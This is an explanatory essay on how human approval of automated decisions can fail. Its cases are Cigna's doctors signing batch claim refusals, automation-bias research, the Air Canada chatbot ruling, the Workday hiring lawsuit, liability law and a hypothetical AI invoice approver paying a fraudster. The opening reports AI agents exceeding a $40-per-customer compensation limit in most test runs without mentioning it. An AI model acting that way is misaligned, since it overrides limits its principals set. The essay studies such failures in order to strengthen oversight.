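Most expense claims are easier than these tests. Claudius had no firm rule on refunds and had to bargain with people who were trying to fool it, whereas Ramp's agent compares a $64 lunch with a written policy. *EAIR* used workflows with deliberate gaps, and Mao and colleagues wrote flawed proposals to be persuasive. The failure rates in those two studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often an expense approver goes wrong. But real requests can be harder in another way, because a dishonest employee has more to gain than Claudius's customers did and may keep trying for months.

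Newer models may do better than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the *EAIR* failures occurred with models released well after those two, and some of the failures involved clear rules. In the compensation experiment, each agent could pay up to $20 without asking anyone, and the company's handbook limited each customer to $40 per quarter. The total went over $40 in 48 of the 60 runs. In about two thirds of those 48 runs, the agent whose payment broke the limit could already see the running total, but only one agent mentioned the limit.

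A human team might well have done the same, since the rule was in a handbook that few of the agents searched and the payment system didn't enforce it. A company with a limit like this can have the payment system add up what the customer has already received and block any payment that would take the total above $40. It doesn't need a better AI approver or a second one to enforce the limit, and can leave the AI to decide whether the customer has a reasonable complaint.

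## Cigna's claim reviews: doctors signing decisions a computer had selected

Requiring a person to approve software's decisions adds little protection if that person signs without looking. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, which reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. These doctors were approving refusals rather than purchases, but here too software selected a decision that took effect once an authorised person consented. Cigna disputes the account, and a lawsuit about it has yet to reach trial.

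### From a diagnosis code to a refusal

After treating an insured patient, an American doctor sends the insurer a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks the diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. Cigna automatically pays the claim if the diagnosis is on the list and otherwise sends it to a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims.

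Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician, who had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed the deficiency. A Cigna medical director signed a letter refusing to pay because the test was "not medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

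Cigna had a financial reason to keep reviews short. In an ordinary review, a nurse screened the claim before a medical director examined it. Former executives said processing a refusal this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Paying a small bill was often cheaper. Alan Muney, whose team created the system after Cigna recruited him in 2010, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would mean hiring many more doctors.

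In 2014, Cigna was considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the list. An internal presentation estimated that this would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost $200, Cigna would have lost money by refusing these claims. On these figures, the plan made financial sense only if the doctors spent very little time on each claim, so their nominal approval was part of the design rather than a lapse by a few tired people.

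Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna couldn't leave the doctors out. A former executive who helped conceive the system said that his colleagues had thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

### What 1.2 seconds leaves time for

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. The table shows how many full-time doctors Cigna would have needed for longer reviews, assuming each worked eight hours a day for 40 days in the two months.

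| Time per claim | Total time | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 16 |
| 3 minutes | 15,000 hours | 47 |

The average doesn't rule out careful work on a few claims. But if the directors had spent all 100 hours on three-minute reviews and signed the rest instantly, they would have examined only 2,000 claims, or 0.7% of the total.

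Cigna also spread the work unevenly. One director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, about 3,000 per working day. Two others refused more than 80,000 and 63,000. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they cleared their PxDx cases, so a director who stopped to read files would have looked slow.

ProPublica took the figures from internal spreadsheets and interviews, and former Cigna doctors confirmed that the relevant column counted refusals. The 1.2 seconds per claim is harder to interpret than the number of refusals, because a doctor who signs a batch doesn't spend a separate, measurable time on each claim. The former doctor's ten seconds for 50 claims works out at a fifth of a second each, and neither that nor 1.2 seconds is long enough to read anything about a patient.

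### Cigna's reply

Cigna objected at once to the suggestion that artificial intelligence was refusing claims. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes and said it was neither AI nor an algorithm. Its page *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* calls PxDx "simple sorting technology" that had been used for more than a decade. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

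Cigna is probably right that PxDx does not use AI. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the system learned from data, and it looks like the fixed rules that companies have long used to approve small purchases. Cigna's denial that PxDx uses an algorithm is odder, since most programmers would call any step-by-step procedure for matching codes an algorithm. But the label makes little difference to the doctors' role, because a director who signs without reading gives only nominal approval whether a list or a language model selected the claim.

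Cigna also says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. If that percentage applied to the two months ProPublica studied, the 300,000 refusals were 6% of about 5 million claims, and PxDx would have paid the other 4.7 million without waiting for a doctor's signature. That would be a considerable benefit to the people who sent those bills, but we can't tell from these figures whether the refusals were right.

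According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company said that each unmatched claim went to a physician for individual review, in batches of at most 50. That limit is compatible with ProPublica's figures. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 takes one minute.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, a court filing from May 2025, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another. It said the directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the refusal if they agreed with it. It argued that the directors could rely on the coverage policy because the policy already reflected the medical evidence.

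If the doctor only has to decide whether a diagnosis is on the list, the software has already checked that and the doctor has almost nothing to add. Deciding whether this patient needed the test requires knowing something about the patient. Van Terheyden's doctor ordered the test to find out whether he had a deficiency, so demanding an earlier record of one made little sense. Reading the case didn't guarantee a better decision either, since the second Cigna doctor reviewed it and still upheld the refusal.

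Cigna stresses that patients have already had their treatment, that doctors can resubmit a bill with a corrected code, and that doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't charge the patient after a PxDx refusal. In those cases the doctor who provided the treatment bears the loss. Cigna also says that savings go to the employers and other clients who fund the health plans, and that medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims. The scorecards apparently rewarded speed rather than refusals, but when one click accepts 50 refusals and disputing any of them takes longer, rewarding speed has much the same effect as rewarding refusals.

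Few wrong refusals would have come back to the directors. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, or 15,000 of the 300,000. For another type of Cigna decision, requests for approval before treatment, about 80% of appealed refusals were overturned, according to a letter to the company from House committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers that ProPublica reported. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't show that 80% of all refusals were wrong. But if most patients pay or give up, neither the directors nor Cigna learns how many of them had a good case.

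### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They say software decided what was medically necessary, even though their health plans promised that a medical director would.

On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects Cigna's argument that it complied with the plans because doctors used the system to refuse the claims. In Drozd's view, nobody can reasonably read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also thought that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't be said to oversee the algorithm. He thought the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that lets only a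 licensed physician or other competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary.

At this stage a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or that Cigna broke the law. (Courts in Europe have faced a similar question about when a person's involvement in an automated decision counts.)

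Drozd also ruled against the patients on some points. He dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. He found no genuine dispute that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had never had a claim go through PxDx. They had not received the letter that Cigna sends after a PxDx refusal, and they offered no evidence to the contrary. The patients chose not to amend their complaint, so the remaining claims concern how Cigna made its decisions. They could win those claims without showing that Cigna should have paid any particular bill.

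Two named plaintiffs remain, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. A third, Abdulhussein Abbas, dropped out on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had already ruled that Rentsch brought his claim under California law too late, so that claim now appears to rest on Dababneh alone. Both still accuse Cigna of breaching its duties under the federal law on employee benefits.

The latest filing is the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) of 24 August. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and eight depositions of its witnesses had taken place. Its last corporate witness is due to testify between 13 and 15 October 2026. Under the proposed timetable, which needed the judge's approval, the plaintiffs would ask the court on 29 October to let them represent a whole class of patients. The court's existing schedule sets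 the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

### Rare errors and careless reviewers

At Cigna, volume and time pressure alone could explain the quick signatures. A director with 3,000 claims to review in an eight-hour day has less than ten seconds for each, even if she does nothing else. But reviewers with more time also stop checking carefully, partly because they seldom find anything wrong.

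Psychologists have studied this with visual searches like those of airport security staff. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and decided much more quickly that nothing was there.

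Suppose a reviewer of AI decisions behaved the same way, and spent three minutes on each of 10,000 decisions.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions | Caught | Missed | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,650 | 350 | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 30 | 7 hours |

The more accurate system still lets through far fewer errors in total. But the company now pays for seven hours of review for each error caught, and the reviewer sees about 140 correct decisions for every mistake she notices. She may well conclude that checking is a waste of time. The company may cut her time or give her more to review, and she will then catch an even smaller share of the errors.

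The usual explanation for the extra misses is that people give up sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, searchers who rarely find a target inspect less of the display before answering that no target is there, and many of their misses are targets they never looked at. A manager who approves an invoice without opening the attachment makes the same kind of mistake.

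*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argues that some misses have a simpler cause: people get used to answering "nothing there" and press the key before they can stop themselves. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. An undo button might therefore help a reviewer who looked at a claim and clicked too fast, but not one who never opened it.

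*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other colleagues tried for missed rare targets. Making people answer more slowly didn't improve detection, and neither did having two people search together, which is discouraging for a company that hopes to fix careless approval with a second signature. Only one remedy worked. When the researchers inserted bursts of frequent targets and told people how they had done, people found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In a later experiment, reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, although rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

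Overall error rates can also hide the worst problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, an expense reviewer might be good at noticing missing receipts, a problem she sees every day, but bad at noticing a fake supplier, which she has never seen.

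These experiments used pictures, and often people with little training, so managers won't necessarily miss exactly 30% of bad invoices. It is also unclear how well the results apply to Cigna, because nobody outside the company knows what proportion of PxDx refusals were wrong. If many were, the directors missed common errors, and workload is a better explanation than rarity.

### Experiments with AI recommendations

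People are less careful when what they are checking for is rare, even without a machine. Automation bias adds to the problem because the reviewer sees a recommended answer before she has thought about the question. Three experiments from 2025 measured this effect by controlling what the AI recommended.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases they were planted in, the doctors' scores on those cases were more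 than 20 points lower than the other group's. The trial was small, but the doctors followed bad advice despite having medical training, AI training and time to think.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates from CVs with the help of a simulated AI. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they followed its recommendations in up to 90% of cases. Recruiters who behaved this way would correct very little of an AI's bias.

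In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions in a labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than those who liked automation. This agrees with the simulated boards, in which a model told to be sceptical rejected most flawed proposals. But the experiment did not assign participants their attitudes, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways too. It did randomly assign some participants to correct the errors they flagged, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Many approval systems also make objecting more work, because approving takes one click and refusing requires a written reason.

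None of these people had been checking AI output for years, and doing so could make people worse at it. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) claims that AI assistance can gradually erode workers' ability to oversee it, as they stop questioning its output and judging it for themselves. This is plausible, since a manager who hasn't assessed a quotation herself for three years may no longer know what a pump should cost. But the study doesn't measure any such loss. A language model generated its scenarios of what might go wrong, and 45 workers rated a sample of them, mostly as plausible.

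### Human oversight as a policy

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies on how governments may use algorithms. Many of them rely on a person who can review or override the algorithm's output. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so laws that depend on human reviewers need a better justification. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

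Green wants a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before it puts the system into use. The public should then be able to review that justification. Green doesn't conclude that governments should remove the person and let the algorithm decide.

He was writing about governments, but an insurer could meet a similar requirement. Before adding the nerve test to PxDx, Cigna could have given its directors claims that an independent doctor had already judged, and counted how many wrong refusals they stopped. If they stopped none, Cigna would have known that their signatures added no protection. It would then have had to pay for real reviews, or leave the test out of PxDx and pay the bills.

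Green's standard may seem too demanding, since few companies have tested whether their human approvers catch errors, even where no software is involved. The Eindhoven travel office apparently never did, and nobody would want it to stop paying claims until it had. The standard is easier to defend where a company cites the human reviewer as its reason for trusting the software, because the company is then making a claim about what the reviewer can do, and it's reasonable to ask for evidence.

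### Blame without control

Such a reviewer may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although she had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming her protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control room operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

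Cigna's medical directors fit this description in part. Their names were on the letters, although they didn't write the list, choose the volume of claims or design the scorecards. Van Terheyden suspected that the doctor who signed his letter hadn't taken much care, and ProPublica named her and three other medical directors. The executives who approved the system had no reason to sign anything a patient would see.

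But the directors had more control than Elish's operators. The operators at Three Mile Island faced an emergency with misleading information, whereas a director who clicked "submit" knew she hadn't read the files. She could have complained or refused to sign, even if her career might have suffered, so she is partly to blame in a way the operators may not have been. The patients' lawsuit also names two Cigna companies as defendants and none of the doctors, so the doctors aren't taking the blame for their employer, at least in court.

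Defenders of human approval can reply that a signature is useful even when the signer barely looked. It makes a particular person responsible, so an auditor or a patient knows whom to question. The risk of losing her licence or reputation can also give the signer a reason to look before she signs. Kiener's example of the lorry driver supports this view. The blameless driver still owes the parents an answer, and the director would likewise owe van Terheyden an explanation even if the refusal had been an honest mistake.

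The lawsuit supports the first part of this reply. Both surviving claims depend on a rule that a doctor or other qualified professional must make the decision. The rule comes from the health plans in one claim and from California law in the other. If those rules had allowed software to refuse payment, the patients would have had much less to complain about in court. If their account is right, the requirement did not get them a careful review, but it gave them grounds to sue the company for not providing one.

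Requiring a doctor's signature isn't enough to deter careless reviews. At three minutes each, a director can examine 160 claims in an eight-hour day. If she receives 3,000, which would take 150 hours, she can't examine them all, even under threat of losing her licence. The most she can do is sign the 160 she has read and send the other 2,840 back. That would be effective, because Cigna would have to hire more doctors or pay the claims, but it is a lot to ask of an employee whose monthly scorecard counts how many she has cleared. The person who sets the workload can change it more easily, so a company that wants signatures to deter carelessness should require that person to sign for the number of claims each doctor receives.

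## Air Canada and Workday: who answers in court for a delegated decision

Cigna's defence is that doctors, not software, made its decisions. In a Canadian case decided in 2024, Air Canada instead denied that it was liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. Workday, which sells personnel software, says that the employers using its software, not Workday itself, reject job applicants. A federal court in California has yet to rule on that claim. Both disputes are about which company must answer for a decision, and neither settles which employee has to explain the mistake, as a fraudulent invoice at the pump factory will illustrate.

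### A refund that the chatbot promised

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

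Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation. To win such a case, a customer must prove that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

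Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The argument would be surprising even for a human employee, since employers are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers at work. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". That phrase is his paraphrase, though people often quote it as Air Canada's own. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

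Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the cost of the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages appear to be C$20 too low. The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and Rivers made another C$10 error when he added taxes to the reduced outbound fare. Readers can find these errors because he listed every amount, but they can't examine the chatbot's answer in the same way because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It may have used a language model or picked from prepared replies.

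### How little precedent the decision sets

No court has to follow this decision. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Moffatt could have enforced the order through the provincial court to make Air Canada pay, but other judges would still not have to agree with Rivers. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. In a message to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

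The decision also leaves open some questions that matter to a company with an AI approver. Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so Rivers didn't decide whether a disclaimer could have worked. He also didn't say what reasonable care would have involved, and seems to have inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the webpage. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly, and found one wrong answer in a thousand, could argue that it had taken reasonable care. It might still lose, because Rivers described a company's responsibility for its website so broadly.

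Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because Moffatt would probably have won the same way if an employee had posted the wrong rule on an ordinary webpage.

### Mobley v. Workday: a software vendor as an employer's agent

Moffatt claimed against the company that used the software, but Derek Mobley sued the supplier, Workday. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He claims that the tools discriminated against him because of his race, age (he is over 40) and disabilities. Workday denies this. A spokesperson told the technology site ITPro that its tools look only at job qualifications and "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else", according to *‘The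 claims in the suit are false’*. No court has decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

The age claim rests on disparate impact, meaning a practice significantly disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a tool gave a good rating to 30% of applicants under 40 but only 20% of equally qualified older ones, and recruiters read only the well-rated applications. Older applicants would have a case even if nobody at Workday or the employer had thought about age. They would have to identify the practice and show that it caused the disadvantage.

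Mobley also had to explain why discrimination laws written for employers should apply to a software company. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 because he hadn't alleged enough to show that Workday was an "employment agency", but she let him amend it, according to Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*. He then added the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. In July 2024 Lin rejected the employment-agency theory again but allowed the agent theory to proceed.

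She starts from the federal laws, which define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) quotes her as writing that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating traditional functions such as hiring. An agent that takes on such a function can be liable too. "Agent" has its older legal meaning here, a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf, so the alleged agent is Workday, not its software.

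Lin was also influenced by what the software allegedly did. Her later ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), repeats her view that, on Mobley's account, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". On this reasoning, a vendor whose product applies the customer's fixed rule is probably less exposed to liability than one whose product exercises something like judgement. But Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and she was interpreting anti-discrimination law, so the ruling doesn't make the vendor of an AI approver liable when its product pays a forged invoice.

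### The position in late 2026

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective of applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020. People have to opt in to a collective action of this kind. The standard at this stage is low. Mobley had to plausibly allege that the applicants had faced a common policy, and certification meant only that the court would have them notified of the lawsuit.

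Workday objected that nobody could belong to the collective, because it didn't recommend or screen out applicants at all. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of a feature that rates how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She added that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. If a higher court agrees, vendors won't be able to avoid this kind of liability merely by leaving the last click to a person. (European data-protection law also asks how much the person contributed, but for a different purpose.)

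More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify wider classes for alleged discrimination based on age, sex, disability and race. They argued that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex, as Hoff reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026).

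Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the existing age collective. If she does, its members could still sue individually, as Infobae notes, but few people would pay for a lawyer over a job they might not have got anyway. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

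This last comparison weakens the plaintiffs' case on causation, but perhaps only slightly, because most job applications fail with or without AI. Suppose 4% of applications lead to an interview when the feature is off and 2% when it is on. The feature would have halved an applicant's chances, yet applicants would report rejection or silence 96% of the time with it off and 98% with it on. Detecting that difference takes data on many applications, including successful ones.

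If Workday wins on this point, applicants will have to pursue the employers, who may reply that they relied on Workday's ratings. This is the problem of many hands again, and applicants can't easily solve it because they can't see which features an employer used. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* reports that experts suggest there have been few such lawsuits because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

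### Why software is not a legal agent

A buyer who signs purchase orders for the factory is its legal agent. She has agreed to act for it and owes it loyalty, and she may have to compensate it if she exceeds her authority. Software can't agree to anything in this sense, has no money to pay compensation and can't be sued. "AI agent" is an engineer's term that gives the software no legal status. American law generally treats the software as a tool, and the user is responsible for what it does.

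The main statute on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent", by which it means a tool. Under section 14, two companies' programs can make a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms, and a program can also make a contract with a person. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to whoever's act it was, and a company's acts include what it does through its software.

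If the factory's AI approver mistakenly orders a second $8,400 pump and the supplier accepts the order, the factory probably has to pay, even though nobody there saw it. The factory's decision to set up and use the software counts as the intention needed for a contract. The Act lets people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a form that gave them no chance to correct it, but it doesn't let a company undo its own software's errors. The factory would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is most likely to help if the supplier had reason to know that the second order was an error.

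The drafters realised that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition if that happened. So far, American legislators have shown little interest in letting companies use autonomy as a defence. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

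The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". It doesn't create a new right to sue, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), written for California's senators before they voted, acknowledges that no defendant is known to have won with this defence. Its only example of a defendant trying it is Air Canada. The bill's opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet, feared that judges would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was partly at fault.

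A defendant in California can no longer argue that the AI acted by itself, but may still have a defence if no reasonable company could have expected the AI to do what it did. Matthias's argument depends on a broader version of this claim, that nobody can foresee a learning machine's decisions. Judges will have to distinguish between the two defences. A company that knows its AI approver misses some forgeries will find it hard to argue that it could not have expected one to get through.

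### A fraudulent invoice at the factory

Suppose the factory now lets an AI approver accept invoices of up to $10,000 and pays them automatically. The pump has arrived, and the department head is on holiday. A thief who has been reading the supplier's email sends an invoice for $8,400 in the supplier's name, listing a new bank account. The AI approver compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record, finds that they match and approves it. The money leaves that night, and the real invoice arrives a week later.

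The factory generally still owes the supplier $8,400, because paying a thief doesn't settle its debt to the supplier. It can't avoid the debt by saying its software was deceived, just as it couldn't if a clerk had been deceived. The supplier's position is weaker if its own carelessness helped the thief, since American courts have sometimes asked which side was better placed to prevent such a fraud.

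The bank carried out a genuine instruction from its customer, so it is usually not liable either. The factory should still call the bank at once, in case the thief hasn't yet withdrawn the money. The vendor's liability depends mainly on its contract and on whether the software did what the vendor promised. The thief is liable for everything, but has probably disappeared.

The table shows who might bear the $8,400 under four hypothetical findings, assuming the factory recovers nothing from the thief and the contract caps the vendor's liability at $6,000.

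| Finding | Factory | Vendor | Supplier | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the thief broke a duty to the factory | $8,400 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The software skipped a check on new bank accounts that the vendor had promised | $2,400 | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The supplier ignored warnings about its email, and a court splits the loss equally | $4,200 | $0 | $4,200 | $0 |
| The bank ignored an agreement to hold payments to new accounts | $0 | $0 | $0 | $8,400 |

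The first row is the most likely outcome, even where one of the others would be fairer. A lawsuit over $8,400 can easily cost more than that, and the factory would need evidence that other companies hold.

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, illustrates this problem with a shopper who tells her AI agent only to look for a shirt, but the agent buys one. The retailer, the AI provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none of them links the purchase to her instruction. Luitel proposes that every company involved record the same reference for the task, and that someone check the user's limits before the payment goes through. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates some of these records but doesn't decide who bears the loss. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents that act for users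 to keep real-time records, but it would not expressly require companies to link them.

At the factory, such records could show that the AI approver had permission to approve invoices up to $10,000, but they might not show whether anyone had authorised payment to a new bank account.

### How vendor contracts shift the loss

A vendor's contract can leave losses with the customer in several ways. It can disclaim warranties, as Ramp's does, so the customer has no promise about accuracy to enforce. It can require the customer to check the output, as OpenAI's business terms do. It can exclude indirect losses, such as the cost of a production line that stands idle while the factory and the supplier argue about the unpaid invoice. It can also cap the vendor's total liability, often at what the customer paid over the previous year.

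A liability cap matters most when the software repeats a mistake. If the thief gets five invoices of $8,400 through before someone notices, the loss is $42,000. If the contract caps the vendor's total liability at $6,000, the factory bears at least $36,000, or 86%, even if the vendor was entirely at fault. AB 316 probably doesn't change this. It stops the vendor from blaming the model's autonomy, but the vendor can still rely on an otherwise valid cap or point out that the factory had left a check switched off.

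These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. The factory can't tell the pump supplier to collect its $8,400 from the software vendor. Likewise, Mobley didn't sign Workday's contracts with employers, so those contracts can't determine whether he may sue Workday. They might still determine which company pays in the end, if one has promised to indemnify the other (cover the cost of claims against it). Vendors often ask their customers for such a promise, and a factory that gives one could have to pay for the vendor's lawyers as well as its own losses.

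A small factory probably can't negotiate much of this. A large customer might get access to the vendor's logs, notice before the vendor changes the model, and a higher cap for specific failures, such as paying a new account without the promised check. The logs may be worth more than the higher cap, because without them a customer may be unable to show that the check failed.

### The manager, the administrator and the finance director

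The supplier can claim its $8,400 without knowing which employee made a mistake. An auditor trying to find out has three obvious people to ask, but the factory may not have told any of them that they would be accountable.

The department head has almost nothing to explain, unless he had agreed to check payments when alerted, or knew about the missing check and didn't report it. He was away and never saw the invoice, and the factory had installed the software so that he wouldn't have to be there. This holds even though he is officially the approver and a badly designed system might record the approval under his name.

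The administrator who configured the AI approver is easier to blame, because the version history shows that she didn't switch on the rule that holds invoices with new bank details. If the vendor's instructions recommended the rule and she had the time and authority to switch it on, she should have to explain why she didn't. If the finance director had told her to reduce the number of held invoices, she was carrying out someone else's decision, and disciplining her alone would make her a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense.

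The finance director chose to let software approve invoices up to $10,000 without human review. She couldn't have stopped this invoice, but changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, and she could have insisted on the rule and on a test with forged invoices before the system went live. If she did neither, she bears the most responsibility. If she did both and the administrator later switched the rule off without telling her, much of the responsibility moves to the administrator. The director would still have to explain why one employee could switch it off without anyone else's consent.

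None of this is likely to bring back the $8,400, because companies don't usually make employees repay honest mistakes. The factory could pay the supplier the same day, write off the loss and never ask who had left the rule off. That would settle its liability, but the AI approver would still accept the next invoice with a new bank account.

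## The SCHUFA and Uber rulings: when human involvement counts

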